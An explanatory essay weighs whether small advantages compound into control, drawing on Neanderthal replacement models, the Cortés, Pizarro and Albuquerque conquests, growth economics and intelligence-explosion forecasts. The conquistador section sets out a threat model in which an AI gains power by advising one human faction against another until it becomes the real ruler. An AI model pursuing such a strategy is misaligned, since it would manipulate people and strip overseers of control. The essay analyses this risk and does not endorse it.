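*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adapts the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe species competing for the same resources. The standard equations give each species a fixed carrying capacity, the number of individuals its environment can support. Gilpin and colleagues let this number rise with a group's culture level, for example the number or quality of its tools. They also assumed that larger populations produce more innovations, so population and culture increase each other.

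A later version by much the same team, Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, is simple enough to work through by hand. Some members of each species have a useful skill, such as making very small stone blades. Once enough of them have it, the carrying capacity *M* jumps from a low value to a high one. The number of Neanderthals, *N*₁, changes at the rate

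*rN*₁ × [1 − (*N*₁ + *bN*₂)/*M*₁],

where *r* is their natural growth rate and *N*₂ is the number of modern humans. The term *b* measures how much the two species' needs overlap. At 0 they don't compete at all, and at 1 a modern human takes as much from the Neanderthals as another Neanderthal would. The equation for modern humans is the same with the labels swapped.

Suppose a region supports 1,000 people without the skill and 3,000 with it, and a population needs 1,800 members to keep enough skilled people. A group of 1,000 then stays small and a group of 3,000 stays large, even if both are equally intelligent. If the Neanderthals are the small group and *b* is 0.2, about 420 of them survive alongside 2,900 modern humans. If *b* is 0.5, the 3,000 modern humans use up what 1,500 Neanderthals would need. Since the region supports only 1,000 Neanderthals, they die out. In general, the less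 skilled species disappears when *b* is greater than the low carrying capacity divided by the high one.

Gilpin and colleagues found that a group of modern humans could displace an initially larger Neanderthal population. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, presumably because the newcomers could then multiply before their small numbers caused them to lose skills. The initial lead could come from better learning ability or from an accident of history.

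The weakest assumption is that larger populations have more culture, since comparisons of hunter-gatherer toolkits mostly don't show this. Wakano and colleagues reply that the groups compared may all be near the same stable state. The later model also assumes that each species learns only from its own kind. The news report *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) raises the question of why the Neanderthals wouldn't have copied the newcomers. In the example with *b* at 0.5, if the Neanderthals had learned the skill in time to reach the large state too, the two species could have coexisted at 2,000 each.

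### Replacement without any advantage

Marcus Feldman, who worked on both of these models, also helped build one in which neither species has any advantage. In Kolodny and Feldman (2017), *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Europe holds a fixed number of bands. When a band dies out, a copy of another randomly chosen band usually replaces it, but occasionally the replacement is a band of modern humans from Africa. More modern humans will arrive if those in Europe die out, but no Neanderthals can arrive from elsewhere, so the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, however rare migration is.

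Kolodny and Feldman tested whether modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals by chance, with neither species having an advantage, in the roughly 12,000 years for which they think the two overlapped. If Europe had 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject this neutral model only if a band's territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. When they modeled equal numbers of migrants moving each way between Africa and Europe, with ten times as many bands in Africa, Neanderthals outlasted modern humans only about 10 percent of the time.

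They don't deny that the species differed. But they point out that Neanderthals and modern humans in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, made indistinguishable tools shortly before modern humans replaced Neanderthals. The full range of new tools and art did not reach Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years after the Neanderthals had gone. The burst of culture in Europe may therefore have been a result of the two species meeting rather than the reason one replaced the other.

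Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, disagree. They modelled 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern human bands in a line. When a band at the border died, the two species competed for its place. If modern humans won half of these contests, they took over the line about half the time. The standard formula for a random walk gives them an 88 percent chance of taking over if they won 51 percent, and a 98 percent chance if they won 52 percent. An advantage that small could easily leave no archaeological trace.

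Chance was also slow in this model. For one species to replace the other by chance within 10,000 years, the average band would have had to die out after only four years, compared with 20 years if modern humans won 55 percent of contests. But this result depends heavily on arranging the bands in a single line, where only those at the border can be replaced by the other species. Each territory in the line changed hands about 2,500 times before one species won by chance, compared with a median of 28 times in a version of Kolodny and Feldman's model with 100 bands in a chain ten places long.

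Shultz and colleagues argue that if modern humans could settle in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals couldn't settle in theirs, modern humans probably had some advantage. A much larger African population also needs explaining, and better technology is one possible explanation.

Other models differ on whether modern humans were needed to cause the Neanderthals' extinction. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that inbreeding, bad luck and other problems of very small populations might have been enough. By contrast, Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes simulations in which only competition with modern humans could explain such a rapid extinction. The Neanderthal case is therefore compatible with a small advantage having compounded, but it is weak evidence for it.

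### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the 16th century left written records, so we know much more about how they happened. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can take over a much larger society.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants rebelled, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and captured the city.

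Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor when they met and ruled through him for months. He then killed the emperor and joined forces with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

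Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were much richer and sometimes had more cannons, and he had no epidemic or civil war to help him.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also relied on strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for over a century, and Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's. If he is right, the conquerors' knowledge of how to conquer was itself a product of cumulative culture.

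In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. On this view, an AI wouldn't need to start out stronger than everyone else combined. It could advise one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler, without any dramatic new weapon.

### Epidemics, allies and civil war

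The advantage in Mexico and Peru may have been large. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) calls the contest "a deeply unequal one", because the Spaniards' enemies had never faced steel weapons, handguns or efficient cannons. Kokotajlo replies that the guns took two minutes to reload, that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that Cortés's force came close to destruction several times. These details show that the Spaniards could have lost, but not that the technological gap was small. It had grown over thousands of years in which the two hemispheres had almost no contact. The conquests are good evidence that a large lead in accumulated knowledge can give a small group power, but weaker evidence that a small lead can.

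The role of disease is harder to assess. After readers stressed its importance, Kokotajlo limited the argument to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. Smallpox broke out in Mexico after the Spaniards had fled the capital and before they returned to take it. It therefore didn't help them reach the city or capture the emperor, though they had failed to hold the city before the outbreak. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* reports that the epidemic also hit Cortés's allies, including prominent people in Tlaxcala, the city-state that had sheltered him. That weakens the idea that disease simply removed his enemies, but the epidemic may still have made local leaders more willing to accept an outsider. *Why did Europe conquer the world* points out that disease can't explain how the Portuguese gained a foothold in South Asia.

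Historians also question who the conquerors were. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall emphasises that black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards they fought alongside. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Restall accepts that weapons mattered but, in a passage quoted by SuperSummary, calls the belief that they explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth". J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states outside Europe.

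Kokotajlo partly agrees, since finding allies is central to the argument. But the role of allies makes the conquests evidence that a group can gain control without having decisive power first, as long as others are willing to help it. Cortés had nothing like decisive power in 1519, since Tlaxcala alone could probably have destroyed his force. He only needed to keep his possible opponents from uniting, and by the time the Spaniards betrayed their allies, those allies could no longer stop them.

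Afonso managed without an epidemic or a civil war, so the argument for such a takeover doesn't depend on either. It depends on the leader's advantage lasting and on some division among rivals, since Afonso, too, relied on allies he gained by exploiting local conflicts.

Subrahmanyam and Parker's comparison of America with Asia bears on this last requirement. In their account, even a slight military advantage was decisive against technologically isolated societies, but 168 men with 67 horses could never have destroyed India's Mughal Empire. Asian armies had steel swords and firearms, and they could get more. In the early 1470s Uzun Hasan, a ruler in what is now Iran, had no firearms and asked Venice for help. By the 1480s his successor was casting cannons with the help of experts from the Ottoman and Mamluk empires. Babur, the first Mughal emperor, used guns and cannons at the battle of Panipat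 in 1526, and within about a decade they were common in the armies of northern India. Where experts could travel, a lead in weapons might last only 10 or 20 years.

Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, which made his task easier. According to Subrahmanyam and Parker, Europeans could expand against the most advanced Asian states only later, mostly after 1650, when competition among themselves had improved their armies and navies.

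### When an advantage brought no control

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards but don't control them, and that leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. This is a problem for the idea that the cleverest species takes over. The post isn't by an expert and gives no figures for how often these killings happen, but the example suggests that intelligence brings little control over other species until it produces something like better weapons, as one reply to the post proposes. This fits the view that humans became dominant because their knowledge accumulated.

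Human societies with better technology have also failed to subdue others. In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with a large army. Much like Cortés, he exploited a division among his opponents, allying with a deposed sultan who wanted his throne back. But the Moroccan army was larger and had its own cannons and firearms. It destroyed the invading force at Alcácer Quibir, and Sebastian died in the battle.

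This was part of a wider failure. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, Portugal and the Habsburgs spent huge sums and lost many lives in North Africa but gained little. The Portuguese also lost Mombasa to the Omanis in 1698, even though it had European-style fortifications, which Subrahmanyam and Parker think were the one military asset that worked everywhere.

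These failures show a selection effect in the argument from conquest. People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that three such victories by people from the same small region, within a few decades, can't be a coincidence, and that the Americas had no other empires as large for conquistadors to fail against. The first point is fair and makes pure luck unlikely. But Kokotajlo found Afonso by looking for a third success, and the defeats in North Africa involved the same two countries in the same century. When an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and 12 expeditions had found little and starved. A fair estimate of how often a small force wins would have to count these expeditions and attempts nobody recorded.

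Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, sees a similar bias in how humans judge species. Humans measure success by technology and control of the environment, at which they excel. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, so they are far more successful if the measure is length of survival. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence ensures survival, but long survival isn't the same as power over others.

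### What turned an advantage into control

Five conditions recur in these cases:

1. **Numbers.** Modern humans probably outnumbered Neanderthals. Cortés started with very few people, but by his final assault he had an army as large as some estimates of the Aztec one.
2. **Coordination.** The winners had to act together at the right moments, though not always. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him and recruited the survivors, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves and still kept Peru.
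3. **Access to resources.** A group has to feed itself while it expands. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links the coexistence of the two species to how many plant-eating animals the land could support. Cortés lived off his allies' territory, and soon after taking Tenochtitlán he sent largely native armies against neighbouring states.
4. **Division among rivals.** Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all depended on local people who preferred a foreign ally to a local enemy. Sebastian's defeat shows that division isn't enough if the remaining opponents are strong.
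5. **The speed at which rivals can copy.** The peoples of Mexico had about two years between Cortés's arrival and the fall of Tenochtitlán, too little time to learn to make steel or guns. Rulers in Iran and India had decades and could hire experts. For AI, the equivalent is how quickly competing developers catch up.

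## What population and growth statistics show about compounding

How quickly rivals catch up depends partly on how knowledge grows. A leader can pull away from rivals that start only slightly behind if each advance makes the next one come sooner, but the rivals close the gap if advances get harder to make. The longest relevant record is the size of the human population. More people have more ideas, and better ideas, such as higher-yielding crops, feed more people. Population size matters because only one person has to invent a new plough for any number of farmers to use it.

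Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *d* × *L*ᵐ × *A*ᶠ.

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it grows, *L* is the number of people looking for new ideas, and *d* is a constant. The exponent *m* measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many people make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *f* measures how existing knowledge affects the search. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.

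Now suppose that *L* doubles whenever *A* doubles, because better knowledge supports more people. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to *A* raised to the power *m* + *f* − 1. As knowledge grows, this rate rises if *m* + *f* is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is below 1.

The table shows three cases, with *f* equal to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In each case, *m* is 1 and the first doubling of knowledge takes 100 years. The last column gives the lead of a group that starts with 10 percent more knowledge than an isolated but otherwise identical rival, measured when the group's knowledge has grown a hundredfold.

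| *m* + *f* | Years taken by the first five doublings | Total years | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 141, 200, 283, 400 | 1,124 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 500 | 10 percent |
| 1.5 | 100, 71, 50, 35, 25 | 281 | 121 percent |

A small advantage therefore compounds into a large one only above the threshold and if the rival can't copy. In the third case, all the remaining doublings would take 60 more years, after which knowledge would be infinite. That can't happen, so *m* + *f* would have to fall at some point, but the equation doesn't show when.

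### World population and the rising seas

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this equation with Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until it reaches the limit of the food supply. In the simplest version, *m* and *f* are both 1, well above the threshold, and the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Population size has a much stronger effect here than in Henrich's model of skill, where doubling the number of learners adds only a small fixed amount to each generation's progress.

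Kremer tested the prediction against estimates of world population going back a million years and found that it held up well until about the 1960s. The fitted line gives growth of about 0.52 percent a year for every billion people alive. That comes to 0.5 percent for the billion people of the early 19th century and 1.6 percent for the three billion of 1960, both close to the actual rates.

Many other things changed as the population grew, so Kremer also compared places. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated Africa, Europe and Asia from the Americas, and Australia from Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger land masses should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Technology followed much the same order, with Tasmania and Flinders Island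 last. Tasmanians had few kinds of tools, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

This is suggestive, but there are only five cases and they differ in more than size. The Old World had more animals that people could domesticate, and humans had lived there far longer than in the Americas. Tasmania doesn't quite fit, since it was more densely populated than Australia.

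The world population series is less reliable than the fit suggests, because most figures from before the 18th century are guesses. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), by the economic historian Timothy Guinnane, argues that the standard compilations can't support economists' statistical work. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that even if the figures are about right, a few separate jumps with fairly steady growth in between may fit them as well as one smooth acceleration does. Separate jumps, such as farming and the Industrial Revolution, would be much weaker evidence that each advance brought the next one closer.

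In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the trend and calculated, partly as a provocation, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The pattern has since ended. Kremer's line would give growth of over 4 percent a year for today's 8.2 billion people, but actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent. As people became richer they had fewer children, so more knowledge no longer meant more people. Kremer's fuller model allows for this.

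Without that link, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n* and *f* is below 1, the growth rate of knowledge settles at *m* × *n*/(1 − *f*). If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows.

### Research that gets harder

Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured how fast research gets harder in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold to keep up that pace. Research productivity, the growth rate produced per unit of effort, therefore halved about every ten years. They found that research productivity also fell in farming and medicine.

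Whether progress can accelerate depends on how quickly research effort grows. Economists combine the two exponents into a single number, the *returns to research effort*, *r* = *m*/(1 − *f*), which is roughly the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles. If *f* is below 1, *r* is above 1 exactly when *m* + *f* is above 1.

Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was around 5. Chip research became far harder, but it would still have accelerated if every doubling of chip density had doubled the number of chip researchers. For the whole American economy, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an *r* of only about 0.3. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these figures count spending on equipment as well as labour, so the returns to extra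 researchers alone would be lower.

### When better software means more researchers

Humans broke the old loop by having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can run another copy of an AI researcher as soon as it has the computing power, without waiting 20 years for a person to grow up. If each copy needs half as much computing power, twice as many can run on the same chips. If AI systems do all the research, *L* in the equation grows in proportion to *A*, as population once did.

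OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and in one set of research tests each model produced about 500,000 tokens in a working day. The 20 million figure assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

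Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that *r* for AI software is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate *r* at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden started from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They doubled this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each larger generation of hardware,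 and finally to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. These adjustments nearly triple the original figure and then divide the result by more than three, so the final estimate depends at least as much on judgement as on data, and Davidson and Houlden are open about the guesswork.

Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that this would at first make software progress about eight times faster. As software approaches its physical limits, *r* falls to zero, so growth stays finite. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

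Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which give *r* values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. For two of the three, the 90 percent range includes values below 1. On average *m* is 1.40 and *f* is −0.01, so *m* + *f* is 1.39 and each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

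However, an *m* of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their discoveries, although researchers usually get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden assume an *m* of 0.6. With that value and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. So even if *r* is above 1, the speed of the acceleration is very uncertain.

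These calculations all concern a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one number. On past trends, developers gain one point when their algorithms become about 15 percent more efficient, and research effort has had to grow about as fast as efficiency. A model that is one point better must therefore raise research productivity by more than 15 percent to produce more than one further point.

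Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If the returns to research matched the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the threshold would drop to about 11 percent per point, which is still above 9 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

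### Chips, experiments and work that only people can do

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

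How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In their main estimate, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, so extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Their second estimate assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. In that case, researchers and computing power are almost perfect complements, and more of one is little use without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and computing power, so neither result is conclusive.

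Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a fixed size, and this is a common reply to concerns about a shortage. But as Chan and colleagues note, the same algorithms also reduce the compute needed for the final training run, so a developer can train a bigger model. If experiments must grow with that model, the shortage remains.

A better reply is that small experiments can often predict large-scale results, and more research could improve these predictions. Some evidence also suggests that researchers can work around a shortage of computing power. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40 percent, whereas the slowdown would be 90 percent if experiments were the only limit. These were guesses about a situation the researchers may not have faced.

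People may also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily substitute for each other, some of which only humans can do. If people do a tenth of the work, AI does the rest instantly, and every project needs both, research becomes at most ten times faster, however many copies of the AI are running. Making AI cheaper doesn't raise that limit. Research speeds up further only if AI improves enough to take over more of the human tasks.

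The same problem can arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can make more efficient. If each uses half the computing power, even reducing one process's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. They expect such limits to produce spurts of growth. Training time is another constraint. The largest runs can take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model in the meantime.

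More chips would ease some of these constraints, and better AI brings in money to buy them. This creates a second feedback loop, but a slower one, because it takes years to build chip factories and data centres.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader prediction that doesn't depend on *r* being above 1. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI models were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a 25-fold annual increase in AI research effort. They argue that if this growth continued after AI had matched total human research effort, the world would probably see a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

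They think AI that improves its own software is about as likely as not to make progress accelerate. They use the photocopier to illustrate how it might not. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, and this helped Xerox's own researchers design a better photocopier slightly sooner. The feedback loop was real, but it died out almost immediately.

The prediction would hold even after such a fizzle, because AI research effort would still grow more than tenfold a year from extra chips and ordinary software improvements. But it covers only thinking, and much of technology also depends on slow work with materials and living things. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive in drug development and particle physics than in mathematics.

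### Forecasts from 2023 to November 2026

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that forecasts made by several methods have moved closer to the present, and that much of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different events. They discuss the survey in the first row of the table, and the next two forecasts appear in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. "Effective compute" means computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

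| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Survey of AI researchers | Machines better than humans at every task by 2047 (median); all labour automated by 2116 (median) |
| August 2025 | Panel run by METR, an AI testing organisation | Chance that effective compute will be growing three times as fast by 2029: 20 percent (experts), 8 percent (skilled forecasters) |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor unaided |
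| November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About 20 percent chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert; full automation by 2040 (median) |
| November 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50 percent chance of the same explosion before 2029 |

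Patel's forecast is a recent change of mind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term" because AI companies were training their models on one skill at a time, such as using a web browser. That training would be pointless if the companies were close to an AI that could learn as people do. As late as early 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

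This changed when AI went from failing school mathematics competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel argues that AI systems are even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method works, and it can find out by trying it. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That is faster than Davidson and Houlden think most likely, but well within their range.

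One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to define a good measure of progress, and that this is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that such measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is a good answer for progress on those measures, but it's less clear that they capture research judgement or other abilities that are hard to score.

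Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how long the software loop would last. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil doubts that a fixed stock of chips and data could support improvement by many factors of ten before the loop died out. He still expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate greatly.

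## Whether the human case predicts a fast AI takeoff

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about chips, data and research effort. An older argument for a fast takeoff starts from human evolution. A modest change to an ape's brain eventually led to cities and spacecraft, so a modest improvement to an AI system might also lead to an enormous gain in ability. That gain might come much sooner, because computers are faster than natural selection.

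Predicting a fast AI takeoff from the human case means assuming that humans' gain in power came mostly from the brain, and that software could make a similar gain even though its makers are already trying to improve it. Concluding that one company could take control also means assuming that the company could keep the gain to itself.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky later expanded his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brains work. He argues that if evolution could have made a human just by scaling up *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative that lived about two to four million years ago, the evolutionary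 path to humans would have been much shorter.

The rest of the argument is about how widely human abilities apply. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and only those that help in the present environment tend to spread, so it can't have prepared anyone for metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yet people can learn both, so brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals must also suit a vast range of other problems. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed takeoff speeds in 2021, Yudkowsky inferred that in some mental designs "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, but they have come nowhere near reaching the Moon.

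An AI system would also have advantages that no early human had. Its developers could give it 100 times as many chips, speed up some of its thinking 10,000-fold and let it experiment on copies of its own code. Yudkowsky therefore expects the world economy to grow at an ordinary rate until AI suddenly overtakes everyone.

The existence of humans proves that minds this general are possible, but it is less clear that a change in the brain produced the jump in human capability. People have had brains about as large as ours for roughly 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 11,000, so most of the gain in capability came long after the gain in brain size. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, saying that later mental tools spread without new brain hardware. But if those tools account for most of the gain, the human case mainly shows what a brain can do once such tools have accumulated over a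 very long time.

Another version of the argument relies on size alone. If quadrupling an ape's brain made so much difference, quadrupling an AI's computing power might too. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, computing power quadruples in about 18 months. This version fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that human abilities came from extra capacity. However, AI's computing power has already quadrupled many times, and AI has improved quickly throughout instead of making one leap.

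### Hanson's reply

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson instead concludes from research on human uniqueness that several modest improvements to the brain made language and culture possible, with no clear change in its basic architecture. In his view, people's power came from the knowledge they then accumulated, which was spread across many people and tools.

Hanson expects machine intelligence to depend on many specialised tools too. He argues that most innovation consists of small improvements. The best locomotives of each period got faster and more efficient fairly smoothly, and even the most famous scientific papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. A project with one brilliant idea would still need thousands of lesser ones, most of which would come from other people. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and in many places,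 without the "dramatic first-mover advantage" that an Econlib reviewer who sides with Hanson associates with Yudkowsky's scenario.

Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, shows that a few new ideas can break a trend. Hanson accepts that it was a jump, but says it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

Hanson's view allows for fast change. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Hanson's list of past accelerations in growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Hanson suggested that another was due within a century or so, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling in a week to a month instead of 15 years. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether one project could pull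 ahead than about whether the world could change quickly.

In Hanson's version of that future, software copies of human brains do the work. Yudkowsky objects that this only adds more minds, when faster or better-designed ones would matter more. No number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human, but a human who grew up without any culture couldn't do much of it either, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better brain from the effect of what it has learned.

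Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks too long, so the steady trends behind it should be treated with care. But he could be wrong about when AI arrives and still be right about how widely it spreads. Hanson says he would be persuaded by a major architectural difference between human and ape brains, or by experiments in which a better architecture makes an AI system 100 times better rather than 10 percent better. He also admits that a small part of a brain could matter a great deal. In a program of 100,000 lines, 100 lines may take up 90 percent of the running time, though the program still needs the rest. Someone who studied a brain by volume could similarly miss the important part.

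### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote what became the standard reply to Yudkowsky in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than today.

The general argument for a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly less capable one that is already transforming the economy. Humans and chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because chimpanzees are the slightly less capable version and they have no economy.

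Christiano attributes the exception to what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees didn't survive by doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them far better at all three, but there was little selection for such changes. When circumstances changed and these abilities became useful for survival, they could improve very fast. Even then, selection acted on individuals, who barely benefit from teaching the next generation, although the group benefits enormously.

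AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If general reasoning makes a system much more useful, they will try to add it early, even if the product is slower or more expensive as a result. The first versions will be weak, and later ones will improve on them. On this account, usefulness shouldn't leap suddenly, because sudden leaps happen in traits that nobody is trying to improve.

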